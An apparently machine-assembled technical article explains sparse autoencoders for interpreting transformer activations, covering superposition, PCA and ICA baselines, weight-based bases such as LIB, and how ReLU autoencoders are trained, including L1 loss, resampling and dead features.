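# Sparse autoencoders as encoder-decoder pairs: from a linear change of basis to gated dictionaries

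## What is being split, and why an encoder and a decoder are needed

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal vectors of a larger one to make those vectors readable. The encoder turns a vector into a long list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and the decoder turns the list back into an approximation of the vector. Each position in the list corresponds to one fixed direction in the vector's space. Researchers hope that each direction matches something a person could name, such as "this text is in Korean" or "the subject is plural". The method comes from mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain how a trained network computes its outputs. Most of the work concerns transformers, the architecture used in today's large language models.

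### The vectors inside a transformer

A transformer language model cuts its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns each token a vector, its embedding. A stack of blocks then adds to these vectors. In the description that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) gave in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, each block consists of an attention layer followed by an MLP layer (for "multi-layer perceptron"). Both layers take their input from a running total at each token position, the residual stream, and both add their output back to it. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write the rule for layer i as

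r_i = r_(i−1) + a_i + m_i

where r is the residual stream, a the attention output and m the MLP output. The stream starts as the embedding r_0. After the last block, the model converts the stream into a score for every possible next token.

The attention layer moves information between positions. Each head assigns weights to the tokens so far, takes a weighted sum of vectors computed from those positions, and multiplies the result by an output matrix. The attention output is the sum of these products over all heads.

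The MLP layer works on one position at a time, in two steps. First it multiplies its input by a matrix to get a longer vector, and applies a nonlinear function to each entry separately. The simplest such function is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The resulting entries are the MLP hidden activations, and each entry belongs to one neuron. A second matrix then brings the long vector back to the width of the stream, and this shorter vector is the MLP output. If h_k is the activation of neuron k and w_k is column k of the second matrix, then, leaving out any bias,

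m = h_1 w_1 + h_2 w_2 + h_3 w_3 + …

So the MLP output is already a weighted sum of directions, one for each neuron.

Elhage and colleagues put the width of the residual stream at hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. A single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. At layer 25 of a 50-layer model with this ratio, the neurons in the layers below outnumber the stream's dimensions a hundred to one, and all of them have added to the same vector.

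To explain a particular behaviour of a model, researchers draw a graph of the computation behind it. The nodes are units of the model at particular token positions, and the edges show how much one unit influences another. A small subgraph that accounts for the behaviour is called a circuit. The easiest choice of unit is a whole module, such as an attention layer, an attention head or an MLP layer, and early circuit studies worked at about that level.

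Suppose a model continues "The parents" with "are" where it could have written "is". The MLP output at "parents" may carry the information that the word is plural, that it is a noun, and that the topic is family, among other things, all added into one vector. A graph with a single node for this output can show that the output influenced the verb, but not whether the influence came from the plural or the family topic. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, conclude from experiments that edited individual layers that a layer is too coarse a unit, and report that single attention heads, though smaller, also respond to several kinds of thing. A finer graph has to split the vector, and the obvious pieces to try are its coordinates.

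### Which vectors have meaningful axes

A vector's coordinates depend on the choice of axes, and for some vectors in a transformer that choice is arbitrary. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls a basis privileged when something in the architecture singles out its axes, usually a nonlinearity that acts on each coordinate separately.

A two-dimensional case shows why. ReLU turns the vector (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate the vector by 45 degrees, we get (√2, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). The results differ, so a network with a ReLU at this point cannot use rotated axes and still compute the same function. The same is true of MLP hidden activations. Each neuron is a real unit of the computation, and training somewhat favors aligning concepts with neurons but doesn't guarantee it.

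The residual stream is different, because modules read from it and write to it through linear maps. For any rotation R, we can replace every stream vector x with Rx if we also multiply each matrix that writes to the stream by R on the left and each matrix that reads from it by R⁻¹ on the right. A module that computed Wx now computes (WR⁻¹)(Rx), which equals Wx. The model's predictions stay the same even though the stream's coordinates have changed, so there is no reason to expect an individual coordinate to mean anything. The same argument applies to attention and MLP outputs, because they are in the same space as the stream.

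In trained models, however, some axes do stand out. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, examined a model with 200 million parameters and found that 20 to 60 of the stream's 1,280 coordinates in a typical layer took extreme values. They then rebuilt the model with a normalisation step that treats all axes alike, and rotated its weights at random. This barely changed its loss (the prediction error that training minimises). They also trained a model with a separate random rotation for every module, which performed as well as the ordinary one and had no extreme coordinates in its stream. They tentatively attribute the extreme coordinates to Adam, the training algorithm, which rescales the update to each weight separately and so depends on the axes in which the weights are stored. The extreme coordinates seem to be a by-product of training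 that the model does not need, and they do not provide a ready-made division of the stream into concepts.

### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

That leaves the MLP neurons as candidates, since their axes at least mean something. But many of them are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several apparently unrelated kinds of input. In the image model Inception v1, one neuron responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The activation of such a neuron is not enough on its own to tell which kind of input was present.

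The superposition hypothesis, which Elhage and colleagues developed in their toy-model paper, offers an explanation. It assumes that a network represents each concept as a direction, and that a vector is the sum of the directions of the concepts present, each scaled by its strength. A space of n dimensions has room for at most n mutually perpendicular directions, but if the directions may overlap slightly, the number that fit grows exponentially with n. According to the hypothesis, networks use this to represent more concepts than they have dimensions. Neurons then have to be polysemantic, because there are fewer neurons than concepts. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) summarizes this as a chain of inequalities: active concepts are far fewer than neurons, neurons are far fewer than concepts, and concepts are far fewer than the patterns in which they can be active together.

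Overlap causes interference, which is easy to see in the toy models. Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to pass five concepts through two dimensions. When all five were usually present, the network represented only the two most important. When each was absent 80 percent of the time, it represented four, in two opposed pairs that each shared one dimension. At 90 percent, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

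When one concept in the pentagon is active at strength 1, the dot product of the vector with each of the five directions is 1 for the active concept, about 0.31 for its two neighbours and about −0.81 for the other two. Subtracting 0.31 and applying ReLU removes all four false readings but also lowers the true one to 0.69. If two concepts that are not neighbours are both active at strength 1, their sum points exactly along the direction between them, so the same procedure gives a positive reading only for that third concept and misses both of the real ones. Superposition works only if such coincidences are rare, so the hypothesis requires concepts to be sparse, meaning that few are active at once.

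Superposition remains a hypothesis. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated it in small networks with synthetic data and said it was very unclear what carries over to real ones. In 2025, Sharkey and colleagues still considered it unsettled whether the hypothesis is true or only useful. Polysemantic neurons don't establish it either, because they could have other causes. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, point out that if two concepts lie on perpendicular directions rotated 45 degrees from two neurons' axes, both neurons respond to both concepts even though the directions don't overlap.

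Bricken and colleagues found that the loss used to train language models can also make neurons polysemantic. In a simple example, a single neuron is either on or off, and exactly one of four concepts, A to D, is present each time and determines the next token. If the neuron fires for A alone, the model predicts A perfectly and guesses among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron, even though the model has only one neuron. This result persuaded Bricken and colleagues to stop trying to train language models free of superposition and to decompose ordinary models after training instead.

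A more radical challenge came in October 2026, in the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire. In a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *I Can See Everything* (2026), Cammarata argues that superposition was not what made the classic example neurons polysemantic. On this reading, the cat-and-car neuron detects a pointed, V-shaped contour that cat faces and car fronts share. A preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B estimated that roughly 90 percent of "neuron poles" (a neuron's positive or negative activations, taken separately) have one main job. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that the essay defines a single meaning too loosely, as IBTimes UK reported in *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. This is a serious objection, because almost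 any neuron has one main job if the job is defined broadly enough. Even if Cammarata is right, the MLP neurons would supply readable units only for the MLP output, through the sum given earlier. Attention outputs and the residual stream would still have no axes of their own, and anyone who wanted to split them would still have to find the directions.

### Coefficients, a dictionary and an error

Every method for finding those directions that matters here has the same form. Let x be the vector to split, with n entries. Then

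f = enc(x)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

x = x̂ + error

The encoder, enc, produces M coefficients, which make up the list f. The decoder multiplies each coefficient by the matching column of the matrix W_dec, then sums the results and a constant vector b_dec, the bias. The sum x̂ is the reconstruction. The columns of W_dec are the dictionary, which is overcomplete when M is larger than n. The error term is the input minus the reconstruction, and circuit researchers often give it its own node.

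In this literature, "feature" can mean either a variable that the model represents or an entry in a trained dictionary. "Concept" is a better word for the variable, which leaves "feature" for the dictionary entry with its direction and coefficient. Whether features match concepts is then an empirical question, and Bricken and colleagues deliberately stayed agnostic about whether a model is in any deep sense composed of its features.

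Decoding takes one matrix multiplication of the dictionary and the coefficients, but finding the coefficients from x is harder. Bricken and colleagues split the activations of 512 neurons into 4,096 features in their main experiment and as many as 131,072 in their largest. With 4,096 unknowns and 512 equations, infinitely many lists of coefficients typically rebuild the same vector. Only the requirement that nearly all coefficients be zero can narrow the choice, and finding the sparsest exact solution is NP-hard, with no efficient general algorithm known.

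Classical methods deal with this by running a search, or solving an easier substitute problem, for each vector. An SAE instead applies one fixed formula to every vector, in which a linear map gives each feature a score and a selection rule such as ReLU decides which scores become nonzero coefficients. Bricken and colleagues preferred this cruder method for two reasons. It scales to very large datasets (theirs had 8 billion vectors), and a more powerful search might recover structure that the model itself cannot use, whereas an SAE's encoder has roughly the power of one of the model's own MLP layers.

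Shi and colleagues compare how many dimensions different procedures need to recover every combination of active concepts. For sparse optimisation, the number of dimensions can grow roughly in proportion to the number of concepts active at once, while for a single linear map it grows nearly with the square of that number. Which concepts can be recovered from a vector therefore depends on the form of the encoder as well as on the dictionary.

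In the 1990s, the neuroscientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field proposed sparse coding as an account of how the visual cortex represents images, in which many elements are available but few are active for any one image. Yun and colleagues applied sparse dictionary learning to all the residual stream layers of a language model at once in 2021. A 2022 interim report by Lee Sharkey and colleagues proposed using sparse autoencoders to take concepts out of superposition. In 2023, Cunningham and colleagues, in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, and Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic followed up this proposal with language models.

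A useful pair has to keep the error low, use few active features for each vector, and give each feature one meaning, and these goals conflict. In *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe the conflict between the first two. Too little pressure towards sparsity lets the autoencoder rebuild its input without separating anything, while too much makes it discard information. The standard measure of sparsity is L0, the number of active features. The standard measure of reconstruction is "loss recovered", which is how well the model still predicts text when the reconstruction replaces the original vector. There is no comparable standard measure of whether each feature has one meaning. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single, easily measured quantity that would show whether an autoencoder was working, and found nothing satisfactory.

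A dictionary can reconstruct vectors accurately from few active features and still explain nothing. For example, a dictionary with one entry for every vector in the dataset would rebuild each vector perfectly from a single active feature. An invertible change of axes is at the other extreme of sparsity. It also reconstructs every vector perfectly, but a typical vector has no coefficients equal to zero in the new axes.

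## Linear pairs: a change of basis

The simplest encoder is a matrix with no nonlinearity after it. Take any invertible n × n matrix A, and let

f = Ax and x̂ = A⁻¹f.

A linear pair with an invertible encoder matrix A and decoder A⁻¹ is a change of basis, so it reconstructs the input with no error term. It has n features, one for each dimension of the input, and their directions are the columns of A⁻¹.

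Because a change of basis can be inverted exactly, a researcher can change one coefficient, decode, and put the result back into the model without disturbing anything else. An SAE does not guarantee this. *RAVEL* (2024), a benchmark of methods for disentangling a language model's representations, notes that an SAE's decoder inverts its encoder only if the reconstruction loss is zero.

Every invertible matrix works equally well as a change of basis. Suppose x = (3, 1), and a later module subtracts the second coordinate from the first, which gives 2. In the standard basis, the first feature contributes +3 and the second −1. In the basis (1, 1) and (1, 0), the same vector is 1 × (1, 1) + 2 × (1, 0), so the first feature contributes 0 and the second 2. A single feature now accounts for the whole output, whereas in the standard basis two features partly cancel. The contributions in a circuit graph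 would sum to the correct output in either basis, so a correct sum is no evidence that the graph's nodes are the right ones.

Choosing the basis requires a criterion other than reconstruction. Researchers have used either the statistics of the vectors or how the model later uses them.

### Variance and independence

A linear autoencoder with k features, where k is smaller than n, is too narrow to copy its input. It can keep only a k-dimensional subspace, and training on squared error favours the subspace that loses least. The solution is principal component analysis (PCA), a result that *Position* (2025), a paper on using SAEs to discover unknown concepts, credits to Baldi and Hornik (1989). PCA subtracts the mean, finds the direction along which the data vary most, then the direction of greatest variance perpendicular to the first, and so on. The squared error of the best narrow autoencoder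 is the total variance along the directions it leaves out.

Even so, the autoencoder determines only the subspace. If E is its encoder and D its decoder, then for any invertible k × k matrix Q, the encoder QE and the decoder DQ⁻¹ give the same reconstructions. To single out axes inside the subspace, PCA must also require that the axes be perpendicular and that each in turn capture as much variance as possible.

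Neither rule has much to do with concepts. A concept that is present with probability p, always at strength 1, has variance p(1 − p). That is 0.25 for a concept present half the time and about 0.001 for one present on one token in a thousand, so PCA puts rare concepts last. PCA also mixes concepts. If two independent concepts have equal variance v and directions 60 degrees apart, the first principal component points midway between them, with variance 1.5v, and the second is perpendicular to the first, with variance 0.5v. The first coefficient roughly measures the total amount of the two concepts, and the second roughly measures the difference between their amounts. If the two directions are perpendicular, every axis in their plane has the same variance, so variance does not determine which pair of perpendicular axes PCA returns.

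Independent component analysis (ICA) first whitens the data, stretching the space until the variance is 1 in every direction. Rotating whitened data doesn't change these variances, so variance can't determine which rotation to use. ICA chooses the rotation whose coefficients look least like a Gaussian bell curve, because a mixture of independent quantities is closer to Gaussian than the quantities themselves. A sparse concept, which is nearly always absent and occasionally strong, is very far from Gaussian.

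Excess kurtosis is one measure of the distance from a Gaussian. It is the average fourth power of the deviation from the mean, divided by the squared variance, minus 3. It is zero for a Gaussian and about 95 for a concept present on 1 percent of tokens. Along an axis midway between two such concepts, it falls to half that if the concepts are independent and whitened. Turning the axes towards the concepts therefore raises the kurtosis, which lets ICA find them. ICA can also handle the pair at 60 degrees, because whitening makes the two directions perpendicular.

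### Testing the statistical bases on language models

In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), Cunningham and colleagues compared these bases with SAE features. To score readability automatically, they gave GPT-4 five text fragments on which a feature was strongly active and had it write an explanation of the feature. GPT-3.5 then used the explanation to predict the feature's coefficients on ten other fragments, five with high activations and five picked at random. The score was the correlation between predicted and actual coefficients.

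They scored 150 features per method in the residual stream of Pythia-70M, a small model. The stream has 512 dimensions, and the SAE had twice as many features. The SAE's features scored higher than the stream's own axes, random directions, PCA and ICA, with ICA the best of the alternatives. The scores were modest in absolute terms. The first five SAE features in layer 1 scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19, an average of about 0.31. The SAE's advantage also shrank with depth. ICA matched it by layer 4, and in the final layer the SAE was hardly better than the baselines.

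An SAE feature is zero on most inputs, whereas a PCA direction counts as active on half the space. This difference alone might make SAE features easier to explain, whatever their directions. To test this, Cunningham and colleagues kept only the K largest PCA or ICA coefficients for each vector, with K equal to the average number of active SAE features. This accounted for only a small fraction of the gap in interpretability scores. They also trained SAEs with fewer features than dimensions, and these scored about as well as the larger ones. The extra features in an overcomplete dictionary therefore made the reconstruction more accurate, but they were not the reason the features were easier to explain.

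A further experiment tested how SAE features affect a model's predictions, without relying on verbal explanations. In sentences such as "Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", the model should continue with "Bob". The researchers ran a larger model, Pythia-410M, on a second version of the sentence with a different name, copied coefficients from that run into the original one, and counted how many they had to copy to change the prediction. SAE features needed fewer copies and smaller edits than principal components. A dictionary trained without pressure towards sparsity did not have this advantage, which suggests that the pressure mattered more than the autoencoder's form.

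A full basis loses no information, but when the SAE's reconstruction replaced the layer 2 stream of Pythia-70M, the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose from 25 to 40. The readability comparison also depends on how the scores are calculated and which components are sampled. *AutoInterpretation Finds Sparse Coding Beats Alternatives*, an earlier write-up from the same project, describes a layer 2 test in which the stream's own axes scored as well as the SAE. Some axes stayed high throughout a fragment full of numbers, for example, so the explanation "numeric values" was enough to tell that fragment from a random one, though it predicted nothing about variation within the fragment. The SAE scored higher when the top fragments and the random ones were scored separately. The same write-up found that in an MLP layer with 2,048 neurons, only about the first 30 principal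 components were highly interpretable, and the rest were no better than neurons.

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* later reported that, in many settings, SAEs trained on transformers with random weights got automated interpretability scores similar to those from trained models. A high score therefore does not show that a feature reflects anything the model has learned. This result does not settle whether one method beats another on the same trained model, which is the narrower question the 2023 experiment addressed.

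ICA may also have performed poorly in 2023 for practical reasons. In *ICA Lens*, Liu and Han (2026) point out that the baseline used an unoptimised standard implementation, which works poorly on language model vectors. On a million vectors from each layer of GPT-2 Small, the standard procedure converged in only 2 of 12 layers. Liu and Han scaled every vector to length 1 before fitting, so that a few very large vectors could not dominate, and accepted a fit once 95 percent of its components had converged. These changes raised the number of usable layers to 10. They also used fewer components for layers that were hard to fit.

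They then drew 50 components at random from each of three models (GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base) and had experts label them. The experts labelled 127 of the 150 with high confidence. For each of these, a second expert wrote new prompts, some meant to trigger the component and some not. These tests supported 121 of the labels and partly supported the other six. One component labelled "gaming language" scored 21.5 on a sentence about a dragon and a "jungler", and 0.16 on a sentence of nearly the same form about dinner guests.

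Liu and Han also ran two tests from SAEBench, a standard set of SAE benchmarks. In the first, a simple classifier uses a few features to identify, for example, the topic of a news article. ICA was competitive with publicly released SAEs and consistently better than PCA. The second test deletes the features most associated with one class and checks whether the classifier gets worse at recognising that class than the others. ICA did better than the SAEs when a small or moderate number of features were deleted, but the SAEs matched and sometimes outperformed it when more were deleted.

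These are good results for a method that needs no dictionary training, but they do not make ICA a substitute for an SAE. The experts did not label SAE features under the same protocol, so the 127 out of 150 cannot be compared directly with an SAE score. The benchmarks used each component's positive and negative parts, max(s, 0) and max(−s, 0), and taking these parts already applies a ReLU. Liu and Han recommend ICA as a first look that takes little compute.

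The 0.16 in the dinner sentence matters as much as the 21.5 when drawing circuits, because an irrelevant component still has a small but nonzero coefficient. GPT-2 Small's residual stream has 768 dimensions, so a full ICA basis gives nearly 768 active nodes per layer for every token, and whoever draws the circuit has to decide which to ignore.

ICA can also learn at most n components. If concepts outnumber dimensions, as the superposition hypothesis holds, most of them cannot have a component of their own. A commenter on *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Directions*, a forum post announcing the 2023 paper, argued that ICA cannot learn rare features because it cannot learn an overcomplete basis. That is a little too strong, since selecting for high kurtosis favours rare concepts.

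### Bases taken from the model's computation

PCA and ICA both choose axes using only the distribution of the vectors. But a direction can vary a great deal, or have an unusual distribution, and still have no effect on what the model computes afterwards. The alternative is to choose the axes based on that computation.

One way is to read them off the weights. Singular value decomposition writes any matrix as a sum

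M = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

in which the input directions v are mutually perpendicular and so are the output directions u. The matrix measures how much of v₁ its input contains, multiplies that by σ₁, writes the result along u₁, and does the same for each other term. Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, decomposed the matrices of attention heads and MLP layers in this way. They gave every singular direction an adjustable weight between 0 and 1, and trained the weights to preserve the model's predictions while keeping their sum small. A sparse set of directions closely reproduced the model's behaviour on tasks such as choosing between "he" and "she". Heads that earlier circuit studies had treated as single units turned out to combine several functions, although Ahmad and colleagues found some of the directions hard to interpret.

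It isn't obvious why a singular vector should match a concept. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, studied this in a toy model with 20 concepts in 10 dimensions and one attention head. The head computes a score rᵀΩs for a pair of token vectors r and s, and they trained it to attend whenever r contained one particular concept and s contained another. After training, Ω had a single large singular value, and the two corresponding singular vectors pointed along those two concepts. They proved that the match is exact when the concept directions are spread evenly through the space, and approximate when the directions overlap little enough.

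In a larger version with 100 concepts in 50 dimensions, the head had to respond to 20 pairs, and all 40 concepts in those pairs lined up with singular vectors. They could do so because training had made those 40 nearly perpendicular to each other and squeezed the other 60 into the remaining space. The method therefore suits the concepts that a particular head uses. It could not have found all 100, since a 50-dimensional space has at most 50 perpendicular directions. Nobody knows the true concepts in GPT-2 and Pythia, so Franco and colleagues could check only an indirect consequence there, and they found evidence that a few singular directions account for much of an attention score.

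*From Weights to Concepts* (2026) takes the same approach to CLIP, a model that relates images to text, using the matrices through which attention heads write their output. It still relies on an overcomplete dictionary to explain the basis, using sparse coding to describe each singular vector in words as a combination of a few concepts.

Singular vectors also belong to one matrix. Two heads that read the same stream have different ones, so they do not supply a single set of nodes for the vector the heads share. The Local Interaction Basis (LIB) was an attempt to find one basis per layer that suits everything the next layer computes. Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, set out to test whether n features or fewer might be enough after all, provided one chose the right axes. The procedure runs backwards through the network:

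1. In the final layer, centre the vectors and rotate them to their principal components.
2. In the layer before it, centre the vectors, rotate to the principal components, drop directions with almost no variance, and rescale the rest to variance 1.
3. For every data point, compute how much each feature of the following layer changes with a small step along each of these directions. These derivatives form a matrix J, the Jacobian.
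4. Stack the Jacobians for all data points and take the singular value decomposition of the stack. Rotate to its right singular vectors, which are the directions ranked by their effect on the following layer.
5. Drop directions with almost no effect, multiply each remaining one by its singular value, and repeat from step 2 one layer earlier.

Because step 2 has made all the variances equal, the singular values measure the effect of a typical variation along each direction. The whole encoder is still a single linear map,

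f = Λ^½ V D^−½ U (x − mean),

where U and D hold the principal directions and their variances, and V and Λ hold the singular directions and their squared singular values. If the model never uses a direction with high variance, PCA puts it near the top of the list and LIB removes it. Bushnaq and colleagues then drew a graph with an edge for the influence of every feature on every feature in the next layer. They hoped that in the new axes most edges would be dispensable.

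Their first test was a one-layer transformer trained to add two numbers modulo 113, which such models do using sine and cosine waves of a few frequencies. Over five training runs, they counted 14 apparently useless features in the middle layer of the PCA graphs and 3 in the LIB graphs. To keep accuracy above 99.9 percent, LIB needed fewer edges than PCA across the attention layer in all five runs, but across the MLP layer in only three. The LIB features were not clearly purer than the PCA features. Among the top ten features in every layer, summed over the five runs, 74 LIB features and 68 PCA features were at least 90 percent a single wave, and the entire difference came from one run.

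LIB did best on a small image classifier. It needed fewer edges than PCA in every layer and every run, and 25 edges between each pair of layers were enough to keep nearly all the accuracy. In each layer, one LIB direction separated animals from vehicles, whereas PCA spread the distinction over several. Setting the coefficient of this one direction to the average for the correct group raised the classifier's accuracy from 47.6 to 54.6 percent, which is good evidence that the classifier uses the direction to tell the two groups apart.

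The method failed on language models. In GPT-2 Small, a token's position in the text explained about 97 percent of the variance in the first four LIB directions, and the researchers found little meaning in the others. One direction responded most strongly to the word "Hawk" in the name of a graphics card and to surnames beginning with H, but neither description predicted its moderate activations. With either basis, the researchers could delete 80 to 95 percent of the edges before the loss rose by 0.1. LIB did only slightly better, and the remaining attention and MLP edges were too dense to follow.

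Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that their starting assumption was wrong and that language models have more features than dimensions. They may be right, but their experiment doesn't isolate this cause. Liu and Han's ICA basis has no more features than LIB, and in the same model, GPT-2 Small, their experts labelled 44 of 50 components with high confidence. The two groups judged readability differently, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that LIB's criterion was part of the problem, since a direction can matter a great deal to the next layer and still mix many concepts.

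### Why an overcomplete dictionary needs a nonlinear encoder

When n features are too few, adding more does not work if the encoder stays linear. Let D be a dictionary with M columns, where M is larger than n, and let E be a linear encoder that allows perfect reconstruction, so that DE is the n × n identity matrix. The diagonal entries of DE add up to n, and by a standard rule of matrix algebra, so do those of ED. Entry i on the diagonal of ED is the coefficient that feature i receives when the input is exactly its own direction, which should be 1. But the average of these M entries is only n/M, so other features have to make up the rest. At the size of Bricken and colleagues' main experiment, with eight features for every dimension, the average would be one eighth.

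Three directions in a plane show where the rest goes. Let d₁, d₂ and d₃ have length 1 and lie 120 degrees apart. The dot product of any two is −½, and the three add up to zero. If the input is d₁, the coefficients we want are (1, 0, 0). But since d₁ + d₂ + d₃ = 0, we can add the same number to all three coefficients without changing the reconstruction. Among these infinitely many solutions, the linear encoder with the smallest sum of squares multiplies each dot product by ⅔, which gives

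(⅔, −⅓, −⅓).

This rebuilds d₁ perfectly, but one concept now shows up as three active features, two of them negative.

No linear encoder can fix this. If one returned (1, 0, 0) for d₁, (0, 1, 0) for d₂ and (0, 0, 1) for d₃, it would have to return (1, 1, 1) for their sum. But d₁ + d₂ + d₃ is the zero vector, which every linear map sends to zero. Adding ⅓ to every coefficient gives the right answer for the three directions at strength 1. At strength 2, however, d₁ gives (5/3, −⅓, −⅓) instead of (2, 0, 0), and the zero vector gives (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) instead of (0, 0, 0).

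The plain dot products of d₁ with the three directions are (1, −½, −½). Applying ReLU gives (1, 0, 0), which is correct, and the result scales correctly at any strength. The encoder makes errors when concepts occur together. For d₁ + d₂, it gives (½, ½, 0), the right features at half their strength. If all three concepts are present equally, the vector is zero, and as Shi and colleagues point out, no decoder of any kind can then distinguish this case from one where no concept is present.

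How much this helps depends on how rarely concepts coincide, which Shi and colleagues work out for a still smaller case. Two independent concepts, each present with probability p, share a single dimension, so that the stored number is

h = f₁ − f₂.

Each concept contributes half of the variance of h, so the best linear estimate of f₁ from h explains exactly half the variance of f₁, and the same goes for f₂. Making the concepts rarer does not change this. Storing one concept more strongly raises its share but lowers the other's by the same amount, because the two shares always add up to 1.

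With ReLU, we read f₁ as max(h, 0) and f₂ as max(−h, 0). Both readings are correct when neither concept or only one is present. They fail only when both are, because h is then zero and both appear absent. This happens with probability p², and dividing the resulting error by the variance p(1 − p) shows that the share of variance explained is

1 − p/(1 − p).

This is worse than the linear readout for p above one third, but it reaches 89 percent at p = 0.1 and 99 percent at p = 0.01, and approaches 100 percent as the concepts become rarer. A concept can therefore be almost perfectly recoverable from a vector even when a linear probe, the usual tool for checking whether a model represents something, recovers only half of it.

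## The ReLU autoencoder and how it is trained

A linear map followed by a ReLU can recover rare concepts that share dimensions, provided that the weights and thresholds suit those concepts. The baseline sparse autoencoder learns them from data. In the form that Bricken and colleagues used in 2023, it computes

f = ReLU(W_enc (x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Each feature has its own row in W_enc. The feature's score is the dot product of that row with the centred input, x − b_dec, plus the feature's entry in b_enc. Because of the ReLU, a feature is active only if its score is positive, so if its entry in b_enc is −2, the dot product has to exceed 2. The encoder subtracts b_dec and the decoder adds it back, which moves the origin to the middle of the data.

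Many autoencoders force each encoder row to equal the matching decoder direction. Bricken and colleagues let the two differ, and they differed after training. Features with similar decoder directions had encoder rows that tilted away from one another, so each feature responded less to its neighbours' inputs. Neel Nanda, who replicated the study on another one-layer model, found a median cosine similarity of 0.5 (an angle of 60 degrees) between a feature's encoder row and its decoder direction.

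### The loss

Training adjusts both matrices and both biases to minimise the average over the dataset of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ (f₁ + f₂ + … + f_M)

The first term is the squared error. The sum in brackets is the L1 norm of f. An L1 norm adds up absolute values, but the sum needs no absolute value signs here because the coefficients are never negative. λ controls the trade-off between low error and small coefficients. Values of λ are hard to compare between papers because some average the squared error over the entries of x and others sum it.

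Researchers want to keep L0, the number of nonzero coefficients, small. But gradient descent, the standard training method, moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, so it needs a slope, and L0 has none. If a coefficient falls from 0.50 to 0.49, the L1 norm falls by 0.01, but L0 stays the same because it drops only when a coefficient reaches zero. Penalizing the L1 norm therefore pulls down every active coefficient at a constant rate.

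Because the L1 penalty grows at a constant rate, it can reduce weak coefficients to zero. Suppose a coefficient of g would rebuild the input exactly. With a penalty of λf², the best coefficient is g/(1 + λ), which is smaller than g but never zero. With a penalty of λf, the best coefficient is zero when g is small enough. The L1 penalty also favours using one feature over several. If a dictionary contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and the unit vector halfway between them, it can rebuild that third vector with one coefficient of 1, which has an L1 norm of 1, or with two coefficients of 0.71, which have an L1 norm of 1.41.

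However, the L1 penalty can be lowered without making the coefficients sparser. Halving every coefficient and doubling the length of every decoder column halves the penalty but leaves the reconstruction and L0 unchanged, and repeating this drives the penalty towards zero. Bricken and colleagues prevented this by fixing the length of every decoder column at 1. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) describes instead multiplying each coefficient in the penalty by the length of its decoder column. Halving the coefficients and doubling the lengths then leaves the penalty unchanged, so the columns can have any length.

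### A training run

To collect training vectors, Bricken and colleagues ran their model on 40 million passages of text and kept the MLP hidden activations at 250 tokens from each, which gave 10 billion vectors. They shuffled these so that each batch of 8,192 came from many different passages. They trained for a million steps and used no vector twice. More data made the features look sharper and easier to interpret. Later researchers needed less data. In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) found that their loss curves flattened after just over a billion tokens.

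The next choice is the width M, which has no known correct value. In Bricken and colleagues' experiments, wider dictionaries contained rarer features and split broad features into narrower ones. The smallest dictionary, with 512 features, had one for base64, a way of writing binary data as text. The dictionary with 4,096 had three, and the one with 16,384 had many more. The number of parameters also grows with width. A dictionary with a hundred features for each neuron in a layer of 10,000 neurons would have about 20 billion parameters, more than many language models.

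During training, some features become dead, meaning they stop responding to any input. If a feature's score is negative on every input, its coefficient is always zero, so its decoder direction receives no gradient. Its encoder row receives none either, because ReLU is flat for negative scores. As a result, no gradient pushes the feature to become active again.

Bricken and colleagues revived dead features by resampling them. At four points in the first 100,000 steps, they looked for features that had not been active in the previous 12,500 steps. They measured the autoencoder's loss on 819,200 inputs and drew one input for each dead feature. The probability of drawing an input was proportional to the square of its loss, which favored the inputs that the dictionary handled worst. The drawn input, scaled to length 1, became the feature's new decoder direction. The new encoder row pointed the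 same way but had only a fifth of the average length of live features' rows, so that the feature would start out weak and not disturb the others.

Resampling helped but did not solve the problem. In the main dictionary of 4,096 features, 168 were inactive on all 100 million test examples, and another 292 were active on fewer than one in a million. Almost none of these very rare features were interpretable, and Bricken and colleagues suspect they are an artefact of training. In Nanda's replication, more than half the features were very rare, and nearly all of those had the same encoder direction. On one input, 95 percent of them were active.

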